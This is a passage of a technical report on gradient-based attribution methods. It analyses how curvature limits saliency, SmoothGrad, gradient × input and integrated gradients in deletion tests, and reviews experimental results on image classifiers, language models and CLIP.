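Designers may also prefer sharper activations when training a model to resist adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to fool it. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) trained image classifiers for this purpose and varied the activation's peak second derivative. Resistance was highest with peaks between 4 and 10. Standard Swish, a smooth function used in many recent networks, has a peak of 0.5, so these values are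 8 to 20 times higher. However, they trained each setting only once, and they measured sharpness with respect to the weights rather than the inputs.

### Training for low curvature

Dombrowski and colleagues tried three ways of lowering curvature: softplus activations, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and a direct penalty on the input Hessian. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and compared each image's gradient map with the map for a slightly noisy copy of the same image. These methods made the two maps more alike than ordinary training did, and combining all three made them most alike.

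Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) measured curvature directly in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, using a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100 test images. Their method makes β a learned parameter, penalizes large values of it, and limits how much each layer can stretch its input. The Hessian norm in the table is the largest rate at which the gradient changes in any direction, and the normalized curvature is that norm divided by the length of the gradient. All figures are averages over images.

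| Training | Gradient length | Hessian norm | Normalized curvature | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 77.4 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0 |
| Low-curvature | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.3 |
| Low-curvature with gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3 |

The best combination cut the Hessian norm by a factor of 39 with almost no loss of accuracy, so most of the standard network's curvature wasn't needed for accurate classification. Each round of training took about 3.5 times as long with the gradient penalty and 1.6 times as long without it.

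The predicted drop is largest when the displacement points along the gradient, and it then equals the distance times the gradient's length. Even in this case, it exceeds the bound on the remainder only at distances below 2 divided by the normalized curvature. This break-even distance is about 0.007 for the standard network and 0.08 for the best one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, deleting a single bright color value moves the input by nearly 1, which is more than ten times the break-even distance even for the best network.

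These distances are rough. Srinivas and colleagues measured curvature at the images, not along the segments that a deletion would follow, and they used the training loss instead of a category's score. Their standard network also has softplus activations with β = 1,000 instead of ReLUs, because a ReLU network would have had no curvature to measure. Their inequality for the linear approximation's error also mistakenly multiplies the curvature by the length of the step instead of its square, which their appendix uses.

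They found that gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while normalized curvature was nearly the same on both. A tester who estimates L from training data could therefore get a value far too low for new inputs.

Third and higher derivatives also matter for a large deletion. *The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) measures how quickly the derivatives with respect to the input grow from one order to the next. On a toy problem with two input features and many wrong labels, a penalty on the second and third derivatives lowered this rate by 41% and raised the test error only from 32.25% to 32.47%. On MNIST, penalties left accuracy at about 98%. Like the CIFAR results, these suggest that networks often have more curvature than their task requires, though problems this small are weak evidence about large models.

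### Slope bounds for transformers

Several recent papers on transformers bound the function's slope instead of how fast the slope changes. A function is M-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most M times the distance moved. This differs from L-smoothness, because a function with a small slope can still have a slope that changes quickly. For example, the slope of sin(100x)/100 never exceeds 1 but can change at a rate of 100.

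A slope bound M can't guarantee a drop, because it only limits the actual and predicted drops to M·‖d_S‖ each in size. The remainder could therefore be as large as 2M·‖d_S‖, which is more than any predicted drop.

Even slope bounds are hard to get for a whole transformer. Self-attention, which lets each token draw on the others, has no single Lipschitz constant for all inputs, because its bound grows with the length of the text and the size of the numbers representing it. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that self-attention does have one in any limited region, and a deletion stays within such a region. But computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard, according to *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026), so no known method is efficient in every case.

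Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a model's layers gives a bound for the whole model, but *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) calls this bound very loose. It describes the average length of the input gradient as a more practical measure, but that average doesn't measure curvature. The product is loose mainly because the layers rarely all reach their maximum on the same change. Bounds on individual components can be tight. The softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights, has a constant of exactly ½, and *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) measured values as high as 0.4995 in the language model Qwen3-8B and 0.4999 in GPT-2. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) instead enforces a limit from the start by controlling the weights of every layer.

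Attribution research still assumes L-smoothness without knowing L. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) assume that both the model and its gradient are Lipschitz for all inputs. They use the two Lipschitz constants to show how a setting of their method affects its stability, but choose the setting by experiment because the constants are generally intractable to compute for deep networks.

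A tester doesn't need L to check the first-order prediction for a single deletion. Pramanik and colleagues computed products with the Hessian for language models such as GPT-J and Qwen2.5, so the second-order term can be computed for models of that size. It is even simpler to compute the gradient at several points between x and x_S. If the dot product of the displacement and the gradient stays roughly constant between x and x_S, the first-order prediction is good. If it varies, its average over the segment still gives the drop.

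## Saliency maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients

Gradient-based attribution methods differ mainly in where they evaluate the gradient and whether they multiply it by the displacement. Each of the four methods below correctly predicts the effect of some change to the input, but not necessarily the change made in the deletion test.

| Method | Score for feature i | Change it predicts | Main source of error in a deletion test |
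|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | size of gᵢ, without its sign | how far the output moves after a tiny shift in feature i | missing sign and displacement |
| Gradient × input | xᵢgᵢ | a small step toward zero | curvature between x and the altered input |
| SmoothGrad | average of gᵢ over noisy copies of x | a tiny shift, with the output averaged over the same noise | missing displacement, and curvature |
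| Integrated gradients | dᵢ times the average of gᵢ between b and x | deletion of every feature | interactions between deleted and retained features |

### Saliency and the missing sign

A saliency map scores each feature by the absolute value of its gradient. According to Simonyan and colleagues, this shows which pixels need to change least to affect the output most. That is true if each pixel can either increase or decrease, but deletion fixes the direction of each pixel's change.

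Suppose the gradient is (3, 1, −1, −4) and deletion lowers every feature by 1. The first-order effects, measured as drops in output, then equal the gradient. The signed gradient's covariance with the effects is 6.7. The saliency scores are (3, 1, 1, 4), and their covariance with the effects is −1.2. Deleting the feature with the highest saliency raises the output by 4. If the gradient's entries came in pairs of equal size and opposite sign, the saliency scores would have zero covariance with the effects.

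Saliency maps of color photographs lose more information, because Simonyan and colleagues keep only the largest absolute value among the gradients for a pixel's three color channels. A pixel with gradients of −5, 1 and 2 scores 5, although darkening all three channels by the same small amount would raise the output.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that taking the gradient's absolute value gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. Their likely explanation is that a white ball on a dark background has positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background has negative ones, though both are evidence of a ball. Multiplying the gradient by the displacement solves this problem and keeps the sign. If the replacement value is mid-gray, the dark ball's displacement and gradient are both negative, so its first-order effect is positive, like the white ball's.

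Yeh and colleagues have some evidence that absolute values also hide information about the model. They randomized the last layer of a trained ResNet-50, which should greatly change any explanation that depends on the model, and compared the explanations before and after. The rank correlation between the two gradient maps was 0.17 with signs and 0.57 with absolute values. For integrated gradients, it was 0.18 and 0.61. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison of attribution methods because the absolute value hides negative evidence.

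### Gradient × input

Gradient × input equals the first-order effect c when the replacement value is zero, so its error is the remainder. A pixel with a value of zero always scores zero. Smilkov and colleagues object to this because, if black is zero, the map of a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball. But zero is the right score in a deletion test that replaces pixels with black, because blackening a black pixel changes nothing. To test whether the ball matters, one has to replace it with another color.

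Sarpong and Commey write that the scores add up to the drop from deleting everything only when the model is linear, but this also happens in a ReLU network with no bias terms (constants added inside a layer). Shrinking every input by the same factor shrinks the network's output by that factor, so the gradient stays the same along the line from the input to zero, and the scores add up exactly to f(x). Even when the total is right, the scores can be wrong for smaller deletions. In the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂), they greatly overstate the drop from deleting x₁.

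Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as an alternative to gradients, but Ancona and colleagues prove that one version, ε-LRP, gives the same scores as gradient × input if all the network's activations are ReLUs.

### SmoothGrad and Stein's identity

The gradient can change sharply between inputs that look identical. Smilkov and colleagues moved a photograph by an imperceptible amount and followed the gradient of one pixel. The classifier gave the right answer throughout, but the pixel's gradient fluctuated strongly. They proposed averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

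SGᵢ = 𝔼[gᵢ(x + σz)]

Here z contains an independent standard normal draw for each feature, and σ sets the scale of the noise. Judging the maps by eye, Smilkov et al. suggested a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies of the input.

If the tester keeps the signs, SmoothGrad is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model, as Sarpong and Commey explain. The smoothed model's output at x is the average of f over the noisy copies. SmoothGrad times displacement is therefore the first-order effect of deletion on this average. If the tester takes absolute values before averaging, the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model.

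A tester can also get SmoothGrad from the outputs alone, using Stein's identity:

𝔼[gᵢ(x + σz)] = Cov(zᵢ, f(x + σz))/σ

For one feature, the proof is an integration by parts. Let h(z) = f(x + σz), and let φ be the standard normal density, whose derivative is φ′(z) = −zφ(z). Then

𝔼[z·h(z)] = ∫ z·h(z)·φ(z) dz = −∫ h(z)·φ′(z) dz = ∫ h′(z)·φ(z) dz = 𝔼[h′(z)]

The left side is the covariance of z and h(z), because z has mean zero. On the right, h′(z) is σ times the gradient at x + σz, so dividing by σ gives the identity. With more features, the same steps work for each feature with the others held fixed.

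For f = x² at x = 3, the noisy output is 9 + 6σz + σ²z². Its covariance with z is 6σ, since z² and z are uncorrelated. Dividing by σ gives 6, the gradient.

Stein's identity also connects a covariance to a gradient, but it differs from the relation that Wang and colleagues were looking for. Its covariance is taken over noise draws, while Cov(a, c) is taken over features. In Stein's identity, each noisy copy of the input supplies one pair of numbers for a fixed feature (the noise in that feature and the model's output), and the covariance of these pairs is that feature's score. A photograph with 150,528 entries needs 150,528 of these covariances to make one attribution. In Cov(a, c), each feature supplies one pair of numbers, and the single covariance is a score for the whole attribution. Stein's identity holds whether or not an attribution does well in a deletion test.

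### The equivalence with a continuous form of LIME

Stein's identity explains why SmoothGrad agrees with C-LIME, even though C-LIME never computes a gradient. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) studied C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. C-LIME makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise to each, and fits a linear regression to the model's outputs on them. Unlike standard LIME, it weights all the copies equally, doesn't sort feature values into bins and doesn't penalize complicated explanations.

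The noise is independent across features, so each regression slope is the covariance of that feature's noise with the output, divided by the variance of the noise. For feature i, the noise σzᵢ has variance σ² and covariance σ·Cov(zᵢ, f(x + σz)) with the output, so the slope is Cov(zᵢ, f(x + σz))/σ, which equals SmoothGrad.

SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree in expectation but can differ in a finite sample. The number of noisy copies that guarantees a given accuracy grows logarithmically with the number of features for SmoothGrad and slightly faster than linearly for C-LIME. SmoothGrad also converged faster in experiments.

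Agarwal and colleagues state the equivalence for any function, but it fails for a function that jumps. For example, if a decision tree's output goes from 0 to 1 at x = 0, its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad is zero. At x = 0 with σ = 1, C-LIME gives a slope of about 0.4. C-LIME can therefore score the features of a decision tree, for which gradients are useless.

They also show that if the gradient of f is never longer than some M, SmoothGrad changes by at most a constant L times the distance the input moves. The smoothed model is then L-smooth, even if f is a ReLU network with kinks. Their value for L, M/(2σ), appears to be too small. For f = |x|, M is 1, so their bound allows a rate of change of at most 0.5/σ, but SmoothGrad changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ at x = 0. The bound holds with L = √(2/π)·M/σ, or roughly 0.8M/σ.

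### What the noise adds

The smoothed model isn't the model under test, however. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expanded SmoothGrad in even powers of σ. The first correction to the gradient is

SGᵢ ≈ gᵢ + (σ²/2)·Σⱼ ∂²gᵢ/∂xⱼ²

They conclude that SmoothGrad doesn't smooth the gradient, because they find no smoothing term in the series. But the higher-order terms represent the smoothing, since averaging any sufficiently smooth function over Gaussian noise gives a series of this form.

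SmoothGrad's correction to the gradient depends on third derivatives of f. For a quadratic model these are zero, so SmoothGrad equals the plain gradient at every σ and does not correct for curvature. For other models it can make the prediction worse, because the noise spreads in both directions from x while deletion moves only toward the replacement value. For example, the gradient of x³ at x = 1 is 3, and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5 gives 3.75, but replacing the feature with 0 lowers the output by only 1.

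Noisy samples can also fall outside the range of valid input values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies them as another source of error and reports that their share can be as high as 12.62%.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how a flat stretch in the output can defeat the gradient. Their example is a network with one feature and one ReLU:

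f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2, deleting the feature by setting it to zero lowers the output by 1, but the gradient is 0, so saliency and gradient × input are both 0. SmoothGrad hardly helps, because with σ = 0.4 (20% of the range from 0 to 2), only 0.6% of the noisy copies reach the sloping part. SmoothGrad times displacement therefore predicts a drop of about 0.012.

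Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, uses the average gradient along the line from b to x instead:

IGᵢ = dᵢ·∫₀¹ gᵢ(b + t·d) dt

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is ½, and multiplying that by the displacement of 2 gives 1, the actual drop.

IGᵢ is feature i's share of the fall in output as all the features move gradually from x to b, so the scores always add up to the drop from deleting everything. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

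### The fireboat

*Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a 2017 post by the same three researchers on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, gives an example of saturation in an image classifier. An Inception network gave the label "fireboat" a probability of 0.999961 for a photograph. The gradient × input scores added up to only 0.000046, and their heatmap highlighted pixels below a bridge that seemed irrelevant. When the researchers dimmed the photograph toward black, the probability stayed almost flat until the brightness was down to about 20% of the original. Most of the drop came below that level, and the gradient at the original image doesn't reflect it. Integrated gradients also uses the gradients at those lower brightness levels, and its heatmaps seemed to capture the important features better.

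Much of the gap between 0.999961 and 0.000046 comes from measuring the output as a probability. A probability p has a slope of p(1 − p) with respect to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and here that slope is only 0.000039. With log-odds as the output, the gradient × input scores would have added up to about 1.2. The actual log-odds are 10.1, and they would fall below zero if the black image's probability were under one half. The first-order prediction would therefore still be too low, but by a factor of roughly 10 instead of 20,000.

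The factor p(1 − p) is also the same for every pixel, so it doesn't affect how gradient × input ranks them. A tiny total therefore doesn't show that the ranking is bad. The highlighted pixels below the bridge are some evidence that the ranking is bad, but only if we judge it by what looks plausible to a person.

### Completeness and the choice of path

A correct total doesn't guarantee good scores either. Haddad, Barkan and colleagues point out in *Soft Local Completeness* that anyone can take a map that gives every pixel the same score and rescale it until the scores add up to the drop.

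How the total is split between features also depends on the path. Take f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with zero as the replacement value. Along the straight line to zero, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. The Shapley value gives each ½. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. However, deleting either feature alone lowers the output by 1, so the equal scores describe single deletions better.

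A deletion curve also follows a path from x to b, but changes one feature at a time. Integrating the gradient along this path gives each feature a score exactly equal to the drop in the model's output when that feature is deleted. Averaging these scores over every possible deletion order gives the Shapley value. Integrated gradients instead uses a single straight line from x to b, along which all features change together.

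### Errors on a quadratic model

Displacement times gradient is accurate for tiny deletions, and integrated gradients is exact for deleting everything. A quadratic model allows an exact comparison in between, because its Taylor expansion ends with the second derivatives. Let S be the set of deleted features and R the set of retained ones. The drop is

f(x) − f(x_S) = Σ_{i∈S} cᵢ − ½·d_S′H_SS d_S

Displacement times gradient predicts only the first term, so its error, the prediction minus the actual drop, is

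½·d_S′H_SS d_S

For integrated gradients, the gradient of a quadratic changes at a constant rate along a line, so its average between b and x is its value at the midpoint, g − ½Hd. Multiplying by the displacement and adding up the scores for S gives

Σ_{i∈S} cᵢ − ½·d_S′H_SS d_S − ½·d_S′H_SR d_R

The first two terms are the actual drop. The error is therefore

−½·d_S′H_SR d_R

where H_SR holds the second derivatives that pair a deleted feature with a retained one. Displacement times gradient goes wrong when the deleted features have curvature or interact with each other. Integrated gradients goes wrong when they interact with features that the tester keeps, because its path deletes those features as well.

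For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with zero as the replacement value, the gradient is (1, 1) at the input and (½, ½) at the midpoint.

| Deleted | Actual drop | Displacement × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| both | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For the function x₁x₂, gradient × input gives the whole interaction to each feature, so it is exact when one feature is deleted. Integrated gradients is exact when both are deleted. Deng and colleagues list gradient × input as a method that ignores interactions, which is true of the linear model they substitute for the network but not of x₁x₂ itself.

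### When each should correlate better with deletion

The faithfulness correlation of Bhatt and colleagues compares summed scores with drops over many sets of k deleted features. For a quadratic model, we can work out which scores give the highest correlation. Suppose the tester swaps one deleted feature, i, for another feature, ℓ, and leaves the rest of the set alone. The change in the drop depends on how i and ℓ interact with the other deleted features. There are n − 2 other features, and k − 1 of them are deleted. On average, then, a share (k − 1)/(n − 2) of each feature's interactions counts, and the best scores are

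cᵢ − ½hᵢᵢdᵢ² − [(k − 1)/(n − 2)]·Σ_{j≠i} hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ

The first two terms sum to the occlusion score, which is the drop from deleting feature i alone. Deng and colleagues write the second term with a plus sign because they expand around the altered input.

Integrated gradients has the same formula with ½ in place of the bracket. When the tester deletes half the features (k = n/2), the bracket equals ½, so on a quadratic model no attribution has a higher faithfulness correlation than integrated gradients. Displacement times gradient has 0 in place of the bracket, which is correct for single deletions, but it omits each feature's own curvature.

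For example, let f = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + 1.2x₄, with every input equal to 1 and zero as the replacement value. The first-order effects are (2, 1, 1, 1.2), and integrated gradients gives (1, 0.5, 0.5, 1.2).

| Features deleted | Correlation, displacement × gradient | Correlation, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| 3 | −0.14 | 0.75 |

Displacement times gradient ranks x₁ first because x₁ appears in both products. But once x₂ and x₃ are deleted, changing x₁ has no effect on the output.

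Displacement times gradient should therefore correlate better with the drops when the tester deletes a small share of the features and the output is nearly linear in each of them. Integrated gradients should do better for larger deletions, or when the output saturates in individual features. If features interact but the output is linear in each one, the bracket is closer to 0 than to ½ until the tester deletes about a quarter of the features, so integrated gradients should start to do better somewhere around there. If the features don't interact at all, integrated gradients is exact for every deletion. These predictions assume a quadratic model and that the method and the tester use the same replacement values.

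### The same error inside language models

Researchers who study the internals of language models face the same error from first-order approximation. To find out which component drives an answer, they replace its activation (the numbers it passes on) with the activation from a different prompt and measure the change in output. Doing this for every component takes a lot of compute, so they often use the gradient to estimate the effects, which is called attribution patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that the leading error is ½·δ′Hδ, where δ is the change in the activation.

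The correction needs the curvature of the whole downstream network. Zhang and Wang found that this was 2 to 66 times larger than the component's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimate with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction. Adding the true second-order term takes about three times as much computation as a single backward pass. A version that divides the change into five steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task on a model of that size.

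The correction treats each component separately. Replacing several components at once adds error from the interactions between them, as does deleting several features at once.

### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues say that an attribution satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, the scores add up to the drop in the model's output from deleting that set. Their n is k in this report's notation. Occlusion satisfies sensitivity-1 by construction. Integrated gradients satisfies sensitivity-n when n is the total number of features.

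"Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks" studies gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT, which approximates integrated gradients in a single backward pass. It proves that these methods all satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. In that case, all five give the same scores.

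The property for single deletions already determines every score. For these scores to have the property for larger sets too, the drop from deleting any set must equal the sum of the individual drops. This rules out interactions but still allows curvature in a single feature, so the result applies to the five methods together, and some of them individually can handle such curvature. For f = x₁² + x₂ at (3, 1), deleting x₁ lowers the output by 9, deleting x₂ lowers it by 1, and deleting both lowers it by 10. Occlusion and integrated gradients both give (9, 1), which matches the drop for every set, but gradient × input gives (18, 1).

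### Infidelity

Since exact scores are usually impossible, Yeh and colleagues ask which scores have the smallest average error. Let I be a random perturbation that the tester subtracts from the input. The infidelity of an attribution a is

𝔼[(I·a − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The scores here are rates, like the gradient. For the deletion of a set S, I is the list of displacements d_S.

Minimizing this is a linear regression of the drops on the perturbations, without an intercept. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best attribution:

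a* = (𝔼[I I′])⁻¹·𝔼[I·(f(x) − f(x − I))]

Yeh and colleagues write the formula with the average gradient between x − I and x instead of the drop. The two forms are equivalent because the perturbation times that average gradient equals the drop.

As the perturbations shrink, the drop approaches I·g, and the formula gives (𝔼[I I′])⁻¹·𝔼[I I′]·g = g, provided 𝔼[I I′] has an inverse. The gradient is therefore the limit for small changes to many features at once as well as to a single feature.

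Other perturbations lead to other familiar methods:

| Perturbation | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| Tiny changes | gradient |
| Gaussian noise of scale σ | SmoothGrad |
| One feature set to zero | occlusion score divided by the feature's value |
| Every feature replaced | any scores that, times the displacements, add up to the total drop |
| Random sets of features set to zero, with Shapley's weights | Shapley value divided by the feature's value |

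The SmoothGrad row follows from Stein's identity. For Gaussian noise, 𝔼[I I′] is σ² times the identity matrix, and the rest of the formula becomes σ times the covariance between the noise and the output.

For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), suppose the tester deletes x₁, x₂ or both, with equal probability. The gradient gives each feature a score of 1, for an infidelity of 1/3, and integrated gradients gives each a score of ½, for an infidelity of 1/6. The best score for each feature is 2/3, which has an infidelity of 1/9 and doesn't predict the change in f exactly for any of the three deletions.

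Yeh and colleagues measured infidelity on handwritten digits and two photo datasets. For the digits, they replaced the whole image with a noisy baseline and used the scores as rates. For the photos, they removed square patches and used scores multiplied by the displacement.

| Method | Digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.12 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 1.84 | 13.94 | 0.24 |
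| Integrated gradients | 2.75 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 1.52 | 15.90 | 0.23 |
| Best for the perturbation | 0.51 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

The scores in the last row have the lowest infidelity because Yeh and colleagues computed them to minimize it. The other rows fit the quadratic comparison fairly well. Integrated gradients clearly beat the gradient when the test replaced the whole image, but not when it removed only patches.

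SmoothGrad lowered infidelity in every comparison. Yeh and colleagues prove a theorem giving conditions for this. The main condition is that the drop in the model's output varies much less between noisy copies of the input than the errors in predicting that drop. They allow a ratio of up to 1/√2 between the two, measured in squares, but it has to be below ¼. Above that, their upper bound on infidelity is negative, and an average of squares can't be negative.

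Haddad and colleagues use a similar idea to construct an attribution. They black out random patches of an image and compare the sum of the visible pixels' scores with the model's output on the masked image minus its output on a black image. They often can't make the two equal for every mask, so they adjust the scores to minimize the squared differences, each divided by the number of visible pixels. This requires only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

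Yeh and colleagues also tested whether explanations with low infidelity help people. They trained one classifier to rely on a picture of a bird or frog and another to rely on the caption next to it, then asked 16 people to work out from the explanations which one each classifier used. People were right 47% of the time with the gradient, 50% with SmoothGrad, 53% with integrated gradients and 88% with the scores that minimized infidelity. But Yeh and colleagues had computed those scores by removing either the left or the right half of the image, and the picture and the caption each filled one half, so the scores were designed to measure the same difference that participants had to identify.

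## Measured agreement between gradients and deletion

The quadratic model suggests that displacement times gradient should match the drop when a deletion is small and the output hasn't flattened out. Integrated gradients should do better when many features are deleted at once. Experiments on trained networks mostly agree. First-order effects match measured ones well in shallow networks and for small changes to parts of a network near its output, but poorly for pixels in a large image classifier. They also tend to rank components roughly correctly even when they get the sizes wrong.

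These experiments compare first-order effects, or scores close to them, with measured drops. None reports the covariance between an attribution and the first-order effects, so they don't test the corrected inequality.

### From one pixel to most of the image

Ancona and colleagues ran their sensitivity-n test on small networks that read handwritten digits, a small CIFAR-10 photograph classifier, the much larger Inception V3 and two film-review classifiers. For each of about a thousand inputs per dataset, they drew 100 random sets of a given number of features, set each set to zero, and correlated the drops in the model's output with the summed attribution scores of the deleted features.

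Occlusion's correlation is always 1 when the tester deletes one feature, and it would stay at 1 for sets of any size if features didn't interact. It fell steadily in every experiment as the sets grew, which only interactions can cause. It fell least in a shallow review classifier that behaved like a weighted sum of its words. All the methods gave the same scores for that classifier, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every set size.

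On a digit network with tanh activations, gradient × input agreed more closely with occlusion than the other gradient-based methods did, as the theory predicts when the output is nearly linear in each pixel. On Inception V3, the gradient-based methods often gave even the wrong sign for an effect. Curvature is a likely reason, since deleting one bright color value moves a photograph well beyond the distance over which a typical classifier's gradient is reliable.

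Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels from an image of a zero one at a time, in the order given by occlusion or by integrated gradients. Occlusion's order lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, or 2.6% of the image, integrated gradients' order had lowered it more. In a quadratic model, this switch comes when the tester has deleted about a quarter of the features. But that figure is for random sets of features. Top-ranked pixels are often neighbors that can substitute for each other, so their interactions matter sooner.

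In a more recent test on time series, *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* reports a mean gap of 0.217 between the attribution-ordered and random-ordered deletion curves, with a standard deviation of 0.24 across 30 series. The ranking seems to come from a gradient-based version of SHAP, because the result depends on a random sample that this version needs, although the paper names a different, gradient-free method. The ranking clearly beat chance on average, but probably not for every series. Each series has its own covariance, so a next step would be to check whether the series with small gaps also have small covariances.

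### Gradient maps and measured maps in segmentation

Segmentation models assign a category to every pixel. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of three such models on two photo collections. For each image, they picked one object category and defined the output as the model's average probability for that category over the object's region. They then replaced the top-scoring 20% of the region's pixels with a mean value and measured the relative drop in this output.

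One experiment compared two gradient-based maps with a map measured by deletion. The better-known gradient method averages the gradient over a whole layer before combining it with the activations, while the other multiplies the two at each position. The measured map records how far the output fell as each square of a 14-by-14 grid was masked in turn.

The measured map gave the largest drops. A mixture of it and the position-by-position gradient map beat the gradient map alone in all 17 runs, although many of them reused the same model and images with a different random seed or setting. Sakib and colleagues ran no significance tests.

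The measured map had an advantage because it came from deletions much like those in the test, scored on the same output. The gradient maps predict the effect of zeroing activations inside the network, which is a different displacement from replacing pixels with a mean. The result therefore shows that measuring finite deletions works better than these gradient scores, but not how well pixel displacement times gradient would have done.

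Some effects also seemed to go in the wrong direction. In one model, replacing the pixels *outside* the region that scored highest on the position-by-position gradient map changed the region's average probability by about 257% of its original value. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so these deletions must have raised it in many images or raised it enormously in a few. Relative changes this large happen more easily when the original probability is small.

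### Deleting words and sentences

Text is harder to fit into the first-order formula. Removing a word shortens the text, so there is no replacement value and no displacement at the input, although there is a displacement inside the network.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, asked eleven language models true-or-false questions about short passages. They deleted one sentence or one word at a time and recorded the drop in the log-odds of "true" against "false". For a given pair of answer words, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's last layer, z. If v is the list of weights and Δz is the amount by which a deletion shifts z, then

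drop in log-odds = Δz · v = ‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(Δz, v)

Since v is the gradient with respect to z, the displacement times the gradient gives the exact drop at this layer, however large the deletion. All the nonlinearity is in the earlier computation of z from the words.

The formula splits each drop into the size of the shift and its alignment with v. Chlenski and colleagues used this split to see whether different models respond the same way to the same deletion. The table gives the median squared correlation between pairs of models.

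| Quantity compared | One sentence deleted | One word deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the shift | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Alignment with v | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Drop in log-odds | 0.45 | 0.17 |

Largely the same sentences disturb different models, but the direction in which they move the answer differs between models. Most of the cosines were close to zero and the largest was about 0.4, so most of a typical shift had no effect on the answer. The size of the shift in one model explained only about 11% of the variation in the size of another model's drops.

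These comparisons show that displacement alone is a poor guide, because it doesn't measure whether the output responds. Since the comparisons are between models, they don't show whether gradients at the input predict the effect of deleting a single word better than the effect of deleting a whole sentence.

### Latent components of CLIP

CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption by the cosine similarity between an image vector and a text vector. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, tested first-order scores on components of the image vector. They obtained these components with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few recognizable components. The autoencoder had 30,000 components, of which at most 64 were active for any image.

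Each component's score was its activation times the gradient, which is exactly the first-order effect of deletion because deleting a component meant setting its activation to zero. The test used 5,000 images from 100 categories, with up to ten components deleted per image, starting with the highest-scoring.

When only a few components were deleted, activation × gradient did about as well as integrated gradients with roughly a tenth of the compute. Integrated gradients generally moved ahead as the number of deleted components rose, as the quadratic model predicts. The setting was favorable because only a normalization step, a linear projection and the cosine similarity lie between the components and the output.

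Dreyer and colleagues also ranked components by each factor separately. Ranking by activation alone did much worse than ranking by the product. In the two largest models, the most active component sometimes contributed nothing to the match or even reduced it. Ranking by how well each component's direction matches the caption, which is roughly the gradient alone, did better than activation alone but worse than the product.

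The scores were less useful for dividing the output among the components. Scaling every part of the image vector by the same factor leaves the cosine similarity unchanged. If the normalization step has a negligible bias, as Dreyer and colleagues assume, the first-order effects of all the parts, including the autoencoder's own bias and its reconstruction error, therefore add up to zero whatever the output is. The scores could still rank components well.

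### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing a component's activation with its value on the other prompt. The estimate is again displacement times gradient. This method allows the most direct comparison, because researchers can check each estimate by making the replacement.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) plotted estimated effects against measured effects for the connections between a model's components. The squared correlation was 0.27, and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. The paper infers from the slope that the estimates are about twice as large as the real effects.

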